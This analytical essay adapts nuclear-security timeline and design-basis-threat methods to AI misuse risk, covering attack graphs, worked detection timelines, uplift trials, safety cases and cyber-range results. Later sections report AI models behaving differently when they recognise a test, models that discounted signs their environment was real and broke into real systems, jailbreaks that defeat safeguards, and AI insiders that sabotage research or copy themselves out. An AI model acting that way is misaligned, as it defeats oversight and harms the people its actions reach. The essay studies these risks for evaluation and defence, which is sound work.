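The timeline method requires an attacker who must finish several tasks, some chance of detection along the way, and someone who can intervene. It does not require physical barriers, and engineers at the American weapons laboratories were applying its ideas to computer networks in the 1990s.

### From fences to networks

In 1998 Sandia researchers Phillips and Swiler described the attack graph in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*. Each point on the graph is a state of the attack, such as having an ordinary user's access to one machine. Each line is an action that moves the attacker from one state to another. Software would draw the graph from a list of known attack steps, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker's skills. Because the graph joins steps from different attacks, it can show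 combinations that nobody has listed.

Each line has a weight, which can be a chance of success, a time or an effort. If the chances are independent, the attack most likely to succeed is the route whose chances have the highest product. Replacing each chance with its negative logarithm turns this into finding the shortest route on a map, which computers do quickly. Phillips and Swiler wanted to find every near-shortest route, not only the shortest, because the weights would be rough estimates. They also suggested using the graph to place a few monitors that together cover all those routes.

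The graph covers how likely attackers are to get through, but not whether anyone would stop them in time. The closest Phillips and Swiler came to including response time was advising that any check for an attack step be run at intervals shorter than the step takes. They had not yet built a graph of realistic size, and they warned that the inputs would be valuable to an attacker.

Hackers can also help intruders on foot. Gordon and Wyss (2005), in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, assumed that a successful hacker could switch off every sensor and lock that a network controls. They combined the two defences like this:

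P_E = 1 − (1 − P_EP)(1 − P_EC)

P_EC is the chance that the network keeps the hacker out. P_EP is the chance that the guards stop the attack when the hacked devices are disabled. In the pump example, silencing the outer-door alarm cuts P_I from 0.64 to 0.10. If the network keeps out half of all hackers, the score for the combined attack is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. This is below 0.64, so the attackers do better by hacking first. If the network keeps out 70 percent, the score is 0.73, and they do better by simply breaking in.

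This formula favors the defenders because it counts a failed hack as a defeated attack. Attackers whose hack fails unnoticed can still go through the fence. If they do, the score with the weaker network is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.64, or 0.37.

In *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*, MacDonald, Clements and colleagues put rooms and network zones on one map. Their simulated attacker moves stealthily until detected, then hurries to finish before the response time runs out. One system they studied was safer than its operators thought because its alarms and access controls were separate. Their main difficulty was that few figures existed for the delay and detection that computer safeguards provide, although laboratories had tested doors and fences for decades. In the paper's illustrative table, a firewall, two-factor authentication and a network access control all have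 the same invented values.

### Mapping the method onto AI misuse

Now take a person who uses an AI system to help with a harmful project that takes months.

| At a guarded site | In the misuse of AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers | Stages of the project, such as learning, planning and getting supplies | Stages can overlap, repeat or pause |
| Delay | The time and skill that each stage takes | A wall gives way eventually, but an unskilled person may never finish |
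| Sensors | The AI provider's monitoring, suppliers' screening of orders, police work | Different organisations run them and may not share what they notice |
| Guards | Account bans, refused orders, arrest | Only arrest stops the person |

The sensors in the table exist, at least in part. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards against biological misuse, places them at the AI model, at the ordering of DNA and other supplies, and around AI agents that can operate software or laboratory equipment. A model's refusal to answer is a barrier, but it works as a sensor only if the provider records it and someone checks the record.

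The comparison is weakest where account bans take the place of guards. A banned user keeps everything learned so far and can open another account or switch to another company's model, so a ban by itself usually has a low probability of neutralization (P_N). The user also resembles an insider more than an outside attacker, because they can stop for a few months and resume when nobody is looking.

### A worked timeline

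Suppose that a project has four stages, each with some chance of being detected when it starts, and that the authorities need 45 days from an alarm to act effectively.

| Stage | Days needed | Chance of detection at the start | Days left at that point | Days left if AI cuts every stage to a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.1 | 200 | 67 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.4 | 170 | 57 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.2 | 110 | 37 |
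| 4 | 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 7 |

Without AI, the critical detection point is the start of stage 3. The chance of missing the person at all three useful points is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.43, so P_I is 0.57. The best sensor is at stage 4, which is too late to add anything to P_I.

| Effect of AI on the length of every stage | P_I with a 45-day response | P_I with a 30-day response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.57 |
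| Cut to a half | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Cut to a third | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Cut to a quarter | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cut to a fifth | 0 | 0.46 |

Doubling the person's speed doesn't change P_I, because the alarm at stage 3 still leaves 55 days to respond. Tripling it moves the critical detection point back to stage 2, though a faster response moves it forward again. With further increases in speed, P_I falls sharply. Speed therefore matters when it moves the critical detection point, and a series of small improvements in AI could look harmless until one of them moves that point.

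The effect on P_I also depends on which stage gets faster. An AI system that finished the first two stages instantly would save 90 days but leave P_I at 0.57. One that cut only stage 3, from 90 days to 20, would save 70 days and lower P_I to 0.46.

AI can also change the chances of detection. If it replaced an expert who might have become suspicious at stage 2, P_I would fall to 0.28 even with no change in speed. But a provider that monitors its users acts as an extra sensor. If it had a 0.3 chance of noticing the project at the start, P_I would be 0.62 even with every stage cut to a third of its length, higher than the 0.57 without AI.

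P_I does not account for whether the project would have worked. Analysts of nuclear sites assume competent attackers, whereas most people who attempt something difficult and harmful probably fail unaided. Suppose AI raises the chance that an uninterrupted project works from 2 percent to 10 percent. P_I stays at 0.57, but the chance of harm rises from 0.9 percent to 4.3 percent. Researchers use the term "uplift" for this kind of improvement in a person's chance of success or speed, compared with using other available tools. Path calculations for nuclear sites have no counterpart to it.

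### Chains and bottlenecks

AI researchers have concentrated on uplift. One approach starts from the fact that a project fails if any essential step fails. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses an argument by Sandberg and Nelson that easing several steps of a biological attack effectively shortens the chain. The paper's subjective judgement is that one biological AI model could ease four of the seven steps. In a hypothetical case where each of seven steps has a 50 percent chance of success, the whole chain works 0.8 percent of the time. Raising four of those chances to 75 percent makes it work 4 percent of the time, about five times as often, although AI has not transformed any single step.

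Others look for the step that holds attackers back. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to assemble seven typical attack chains. They identified the stages of each chain that take attackers the most resources, and proposed judging an AI model by how far it reduces the resources those stages need. A nuclear analyst would also ask whether such a stage comes before or after the last useful alarm. Stage 2 of the invented project takes 60 days, but shortening it doesn't help the person escape interruption, because it comes before that alarm.

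### Putting numbers on expected harm

SaferAI, a research organisation, has produced the most detailed numerical models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four factors:

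expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. For each factor, the researchers first estimated a value without useful AI. They then asked experts how that value would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on Cybench or BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried this for a single factor, the creation of malware.

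A shortage of experts limited this work too. The team approached 43, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates for one model, so for the other eight models the team used an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five invented specialists. For the model that both groups estimated, the AI system's probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and the two groups' figures for the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

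Estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it in seven of the nine models, and lower in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the lower estimates partly to the AI estimators' tendency to narrow the range of uncertainty. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

Nuclear analysts leave out how often people attack. SaferAI has good reason to include it, since AI may increase the number of people who try, and cybercrime is common enough to provide a starting figure. But its models don't include the timing of an attack or a response force. They treat the chance of evading detection as part of the chance of success, and they leave out how defenders might react to AI. They also follow one typical sequence of steps for each kind of attack, whereas a nuclear path program searches for the weakest path.

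Biological misuse is harder to quantify. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used much the same formula to compare AI companies' safety thresholds. They got a provisional result for cyberattacks but found too little evidence to give a number for biological misuse. Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, use a four-stage attack tree to score biological misuse by novices. Righetti and Halstead, whose work the SaferAI method paper summarizes, ask how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI made a given share of science students able to do a difficult laboratory task. They assume that AI has this effect, as nuclear analysts assume that an attack occurs.

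### A safety case with a clock

The work closest to timely detection is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), safety cases account for most of the structured analysis of AI scenarios so far. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary company whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. It works in four steps:

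1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need.
2. A paid red team, meaning people hired to act as attackers, tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The company records how much time each success costs. When a tester would have lost an account, the company adds the estimated time needed to get a new one.
3. A model converts this time into risk. It uses experts' estimates of how many people try each year, how long they are willing to spend, how the chance of success grows with time, and the damage from a success.
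4. The company keeps testing after release, and corrects any problem within a month of finding that the risk is heading for its limit.

The third step treats safeguards as delay. Suppose a person makes two useful requests a day, and getting round the safeguards adds a day to each. In 45 days the person gets 30 answers, which would have taken 15 days without safeguards. Someone willing to spend 45 days therefore has the same chance of success as they would have had in 15 days without them. Account bans also count as delay, although the imaginary company reports the worst cases to the police.

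The red team's job resembles barrier tests, in which people are timed as they attack a door with tools. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the expected novices, earn more when they succeed, and own no shares in the company, which would make them more independent than the nuclear industry's mock attackers have ever been.

The fourth step compares how long misuse takes with how long the company takes to respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the assistant answer any request as if it had no safeguards. With their illustrative figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because people still needed time to finish their projects. A one-month response would therefore be quick enough if the company noticed the jailbreak within about two months. A nuclear analyst would recognize this argument,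 but would want to know how the answer changes if AI shortens the projects. If the three months became three weeks, a one-month response would come too late.

Clymer and colleagues accept that the case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or happen within days. They call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs.

### Guessed inputs

Nuclear analysts also lack real attacks to check their models against, but they can time a guard's response or test a sensor. An AI provider can test its monitoring similarly, but no comparable test can show how many people would attempt a rare kind of attack or how long they would persist. Anterola and colleagues describe all the values in their cyber calculation as their own assumptions, and their figure for yearly cybercrime damage without AI ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

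Errors in the factors multiply, so if each of SaferAI's four factors were estimated at half its true value, the estimate of harm would be one-sixteenth of the true value. Dependence between steps can matter as much. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that most models treat their inputs as independent, though an AI system that is good at one step is likely to be good at others. Five steps that each succeed half the time will all succeed about 3 percent of the time if they are independent, but 50 percent of the time if one shared ability decides all five.

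Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the harm and still rank the same safeguard first, which is often enough for a decision. The worked timeline partly supports this. Reducing the detection chance at stage 2 from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers P_I from 0.57 to 0.42, but a better sensor at stage 4 is useless with either value.

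### Unknown paths

General-purpose AI has no boundary that an analyst can walk round to list nearly all the ways in, as they can at a nuclear site. Jackson and colleagues warn that models of a few chosen scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk. That is enough for comparing safeguards but not for declaring a system safe. The rule that a site's score is the score of its weakest path is also hard to apply to AI, because the weakest path may be one that nobody has modelled.

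### Many attackers at once

A design basis threat describes one attack, but an AI provider may face many, and a small chance of harm from each adds up. In the worked example, each project has a 0.9 percent chance of causing harm before AI raises anybody's skill. With 100 independent projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58 percent. Keeping that chance below 5 percent would require a P_I of about 0.97.

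The projects would not be independent either. A published jailbreak helps all of them at once, much as a failed radio blocks every alarm at a site. It might also tempt more people to try, though Clymer and colleagues assume that it would not.

Having many users also makes it harder to respond in time. Suppose that a provider has 100 million users, ten of whom have such a project, and that its monitoring flags three of the ten and one in 100,000 of the rest. Staff would have to find the three real cases among about 1,000 false ones. A similar problem wore down the guards at Y-12. If the backlog lengthened the response time from 45 days to 120, P_I in the worked example would fall to 0.46, even if AI gave the project no help.

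### Copied model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model privately. The provider can't see what such a user asks and has no account to ban. In the worked example, with AI cutting every stage to a third of its length, losing the provider's sensor lowers P_I from 0.62 to 0.46. The remaining protection comes from suppliers and police, who can still notice the stages that happen outside the computer. A cyberattack may have no such stages, so the first alarm may come from the victim's own network.

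Anterola and colleagues use a multiplier to represent how the method of release affects the harm from a model. They set it at 1 for a model offered through a public online service and allow it to exceed 1 for openly released weights, because users can also remove the safeguards and adapt the model. They have no measurements from which to set its size. Clymer and colleagues exclude open weights from their safety case because it depends on the company being able to restrict access within a month, which a company can't do once others have copies of the weights.

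## Can testing against a fixed adversary work for AI?

Models of AI misuse depend on guessed inputs, and a mock attack can replace some of those guesses with observed results. AI researchers already run three kinds of test that resemble mock attacks, but each omits part of a force-on-force exercise.

| Test | Who attacks | What defends | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Recruits of a stated skill, with and without AI | The difficulty of the task | Anyone trying to catch them |
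| Safeguard test | Experts, or a set of known attacks | The provider's safeguards | Any attempt to use the answers |
| Cyber range (a simulated network) | An AI model | The network's security settings and software | Staff who respond to alarms |

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in mid-2025. The trial gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience a chain of tasks that resembles the work of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. Nobody taught the participants any technique, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

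Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The trial was too small to rule out uplift, since the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it 2.6-fold. With so few successes, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, so more of its members might have finished if they had had more time.

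In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial done at a computer, the results were different: AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Answering questions is one part of the job, much as a sensor is one part of a site's security, and the large gain there did not clearly carry over to the full sequence of laboratory work. Both trials used models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about what models from late 2026 could do.

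### Testing the safeguards

In August 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported testing company safeguards against a fixed set of widely known attacks, and several leading models missed its minimum standard. Using the same set for every model lets outsiders compare companies. But as with the inspectors' lists that GAO criticized in 1973, a company can correct its response to each attack in the set and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

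### A network without guards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the most striking cyber result on 1 December 2026. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional research company. A security company helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The AI had to take administrative control of the research section, and the builders had not deliberately left a way in.

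| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a fault unrelated to the model stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. At 95 percent confidence, twelve successes in a row rule out a true success rate below about 78 percent. The two wins by a plant's guards rule out only a rate below about 22 percent.

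But the 78 percent applies only to this network under these conditions, which favoured the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were off. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff, human or AI, to investigate and respond. Testers had switched off one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In nuclear terms, AISI tested the barriers and some of the sensors without any guards.

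Defenders might have changed the result, depending on how fast they worked. Suppose the first alarm anyone takes seriously comes halfway through the attack, at five in the afternoon, and the security team works office hours, so no one responds for 16 hours. GPT-6 Astra would still need about 21 hours from the alarm to finish the attack, so the team could stop it in time. GPT-6.2 Astra would need less than eight, so it would finish before the team responded. An attacker who has to avoid detection might also go more slowly, which AISI's range did not measure.

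### What the nuclear template would add

A written description of the assumed attacker would specify what each of these tests measures. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, asks whether testers should count a model as dangerous if it succeeds in any of five attempts or in any of a hundred. The choice implies an assumption about how much time and money the attacker has. If an attack works 1 percent of the time, an attacker who tries five times has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries a hundred times has about a 63 percent chance. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model and reach opposite conclusions because they assumed different numbers of attempts.

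An agreed pass mark would define how much help is too much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials with 8 to 153 human participants. The trials' results range from no significant uplift to a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. How large a gain should block a release is a policy question, like the size of the attacking force at a nuclear plant, and each company currently decides for itself.

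Testing the whole system would show whether its parts make up for each other's weaknesses or fail together, which testing each part separately can't show. A model that answers dangerous questions may be less of a concern if the provider notices who asks, and more of a concern if the model also helps with the practical work.

AI tests could be repeated far more often than nuclear ones. A plant can't run enough exercises for its guards to win the 29 in a row that would show a 90 percent success rate, but 29 runs of Zero Energy would cost under $5,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. Uplift trials are harder to repeat because they need hundreds of people and weeks of laboratory time.

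### Who has written down the attacker?

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for AI under the name "design basis threat", but several proposals are similar. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) suggested that developers check their defences by simulating attacks from known kinds of adversary. The think tank IAPS (2024) asked the American standards agency NIST for guidance on simulating well-resourced, persistent attackers. Zhang describes the attacker in the most detail, and proposes specifying six attributes before any test begins: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

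Company safety frameworks already name attackers, unevenly. Zhang collected every description in the frameworks that twelve developers had published by April 2026. Some examples:

| Company | Attacker in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse | Attacker in cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
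| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds and, at a higher level, expert-backed teams with moderate resources | None described |
| Magic | A malicious non-expert, or an expert | A talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Nvidia | None described | None described |

Magic describes its cyber attacker specifically enough to test against. Several frameworks use the phrase "well-resourced" group, which is too vague because a tester can't tell how many people to hire or how long to give them. The larger difference from the nuclear DBT is that each AI company describes its own threat and can revise it, whereas the NRC sets one threat for every power station.

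Work on the theft of AI models has produced something closer to an official scale. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, sorts thieves into five tiers, from amateurs to the most capable states running their top-priority operations. Zhang summarises the second tier as one skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. A company could hire a tester who fits that description.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a policy proposal, would have the US government sort AI models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each level. This resembles the categories for nuclear material more than the DBT. The levels would determine how strongly a company should protect a model, but testing that protection would still require an attacker to test it against.

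### An adversary that goes out of date

A design basis threat can stay in place for years because guns, trucks and explosives change slowly, but AI models change quickly. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could do reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then exceeded that trend. AISI's estimate in November 2025 had been eight months. At the faster rate, task length would grow about 200-fold over one three-year cycle of NRC inspections, compared with the 23-fold growth that the earlier estimate would have predicted.

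Test results go out of date just as quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's earlier and easier range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and by December two models were finishing the hardest one every time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, reports that success on the easy problems in one of its test sets rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for its successor. Companies also change a model's safeguards and tools between releases, which can alter the result, whereas the NRC can reasonably assume that a plant it tested last year has the same walls.

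Attackers get better AI tools too. The NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, helped by cheap models whose weights anyone can download (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, warns that AI may help attackers overcome the barriers that have protected nuclear material and facilities. That would make the nuclear DBT outdated.

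According to the NCSC's report, none of the weaknesses that these attackers exploited was new, which is one point in favour of a fixed test. A standard set of known attacks would therefore cover many of the attacks organisations currently suffer, provided testers ran it at the speed of the latest AI. The skills and methods on the list could stay the same for a while, but the tools would need updating every few months.

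### No fence

A public AI model has no boundary like a nuclear site's. People can reach it from anywhere through a website or other companies' products, or run a downloaded copy on their own machines, and the harm happens in places the provider has never seen. There is also no single target to protect. The same model might help someone attack a hospital's network or make a poison, and a test of one shows little about the other. Testers can still study a chosen product against a chosen misuse, but they can't produce a score for "the site" because nobody can say where the site ends. Gibbons (2026) argues more generally in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and the analogy does fail on this point.

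### Attacks by the thousand

Because so many people can try to misuse an AI system, its provider needs a much higher success rate than a nuclear plant does. If its safeguards stop nine misuse attempts in ten and people make 10,000 attempts a month, 1,000 get through. The provider would want to stop something like 99.9 percent. Showing that rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 test attempts with no failures. Automated testing can run that many, but only with methods the testers know.

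Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence than failing one, as it is for a nuclear plant's guards. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. That month Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Zhang reports both statements. Nuclear regulators face a similar difficulty, but they have far more supporting evidence to rely on.

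### Models that recognise a test

Guards who know the date of an exercise can make sure they are awake and at their posts. An AI model that picks up signs of a test may also behave unusually well. In a safeguard test, where the model acts as a guard, recognising the test would make it look safer than it is in daily use. In a cyber range, the model is the attacker. If it held back, it would resemble the mock attackers of the 1990s who had an interest in losing, and testers would underestimate the danger.

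There is some evidence of this. AISI reran a scenario in which a Claude model had misbehaved, and reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models attacked less and more often said they were being tested. They may have attacked less because they behaved better, because they recognised the test, or both.

The opposite mistake, taking a real system for a test, has done more visible damage. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. In the cases Anthropic disclosed, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026)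 found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. AI testers therefore have to worry about the attacker misreading the situation, whereas nuclear testers worry that guards will take an exercise for a real attack.

AI testers can run a scenario hundreds of times with fresh copies of a model, changing only the clues that suggest a test, to see whether the model behaves differently. The NRC can't do this with a plant's guards, because they remember the last exercise and it can't be repeated hundreds of times. The method is still imperfect, since a model's training data may include descriptions of published tests.

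### Companies that test themselves

The NRC decided in 2026 to move towards watching exercises that plant owners run. AI companies have run most of the tests on their systems themselves from the start. According to the November framework, developers police themselves and outsiders usually step in only after something has gone wrong.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published the same month, describes a developer's tests of its own model. Its uplift trial compared ten novices who used the model, Beam, with ten who used a rival, Kimi K3. Each had to plan how to make a virus that could be used as a weapon. The average scores were 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi users, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, so the averages come from only three people. The report states that the difference is not statistically significant. In the trial's favour, participants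 did not know which model they were using, and outside specialists helped to write the marking criteria.

The choice of comparison matters more than the sample size. Comparing a new model with a rival that people can already use is a reasonable way to measure what its release would add, but if every company does this, the baseline rises with each release. Suppose each new model improves a novice's chance of success by a fifth over the last. A trial with twenty people would be too small to detect the difference, so each release would appear to add nothing, yet after five releases the novice's chance would be about 2.5 times what it was. A plant owner can't argue that its fence need only be as good as its neighbour's, because the DBT is fixed. An independent body could fix the baseline for AI in the same way, for example by always including a group with no AI.

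Some AI testing is already done by outsiders. AISI, part of the British government, chose the network on which test results contradicted expectations about OpenAI's models, but its access to versions without safeguards presumably depended on OpenAI's cooperation. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, and outlined a stronger arrangement for protecting AI companies against theft and misuse. Congress would require high-risk developers to accept inspections and independent penetration tests by the government. They expect this option to provide the most security and cost industry the most.

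### Which parts transfer?

The five elements of the nuclear template need different conditions to work for AI.

| Element | Does it transfer? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Written adversary | Yes | It states skill, time, money, number of attempts and AI tools, and it carries an expiry date |
| Agreed pass mark | In part | It applies to one product and one kind of misuse, and allows for the number of attempts the public will make |
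| Independent testers | Yes | They have a right of access, and they choose the baseline and the attacks |
| Test of the whole system | In part | Ranges include defenders, and testers run the model with safeguards on as well as off |
| Repetition | Yes, more cheaply than at a plant, except in human trials | Testers vary the network and the clues, because repeating one range measures only that range |

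The expiry date on a test result is the condition most foreign to nuclear practice. If AI capability doubles every 4.7 months, a company that wants a result to hold for a year needs a margin of about sixfold on the day of the test. With a smaller margin, it has to test again sooner.

The template fits AI best at the company that builds the model, because the company has a site to guard. Its buildings, computers and staff have a boundary, the model's weights are a target in a known place, and an outside team could try to steal them. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to protect AI systems against nearly all attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists what such a company must protect, including its models, research and training inputs. A force-on-force exercise could test that protection with few changes, except for a new kind of insider, an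 AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out. The standard treats such a model as a distinct insider threat, but its current version contains no measures designed specifically against one.
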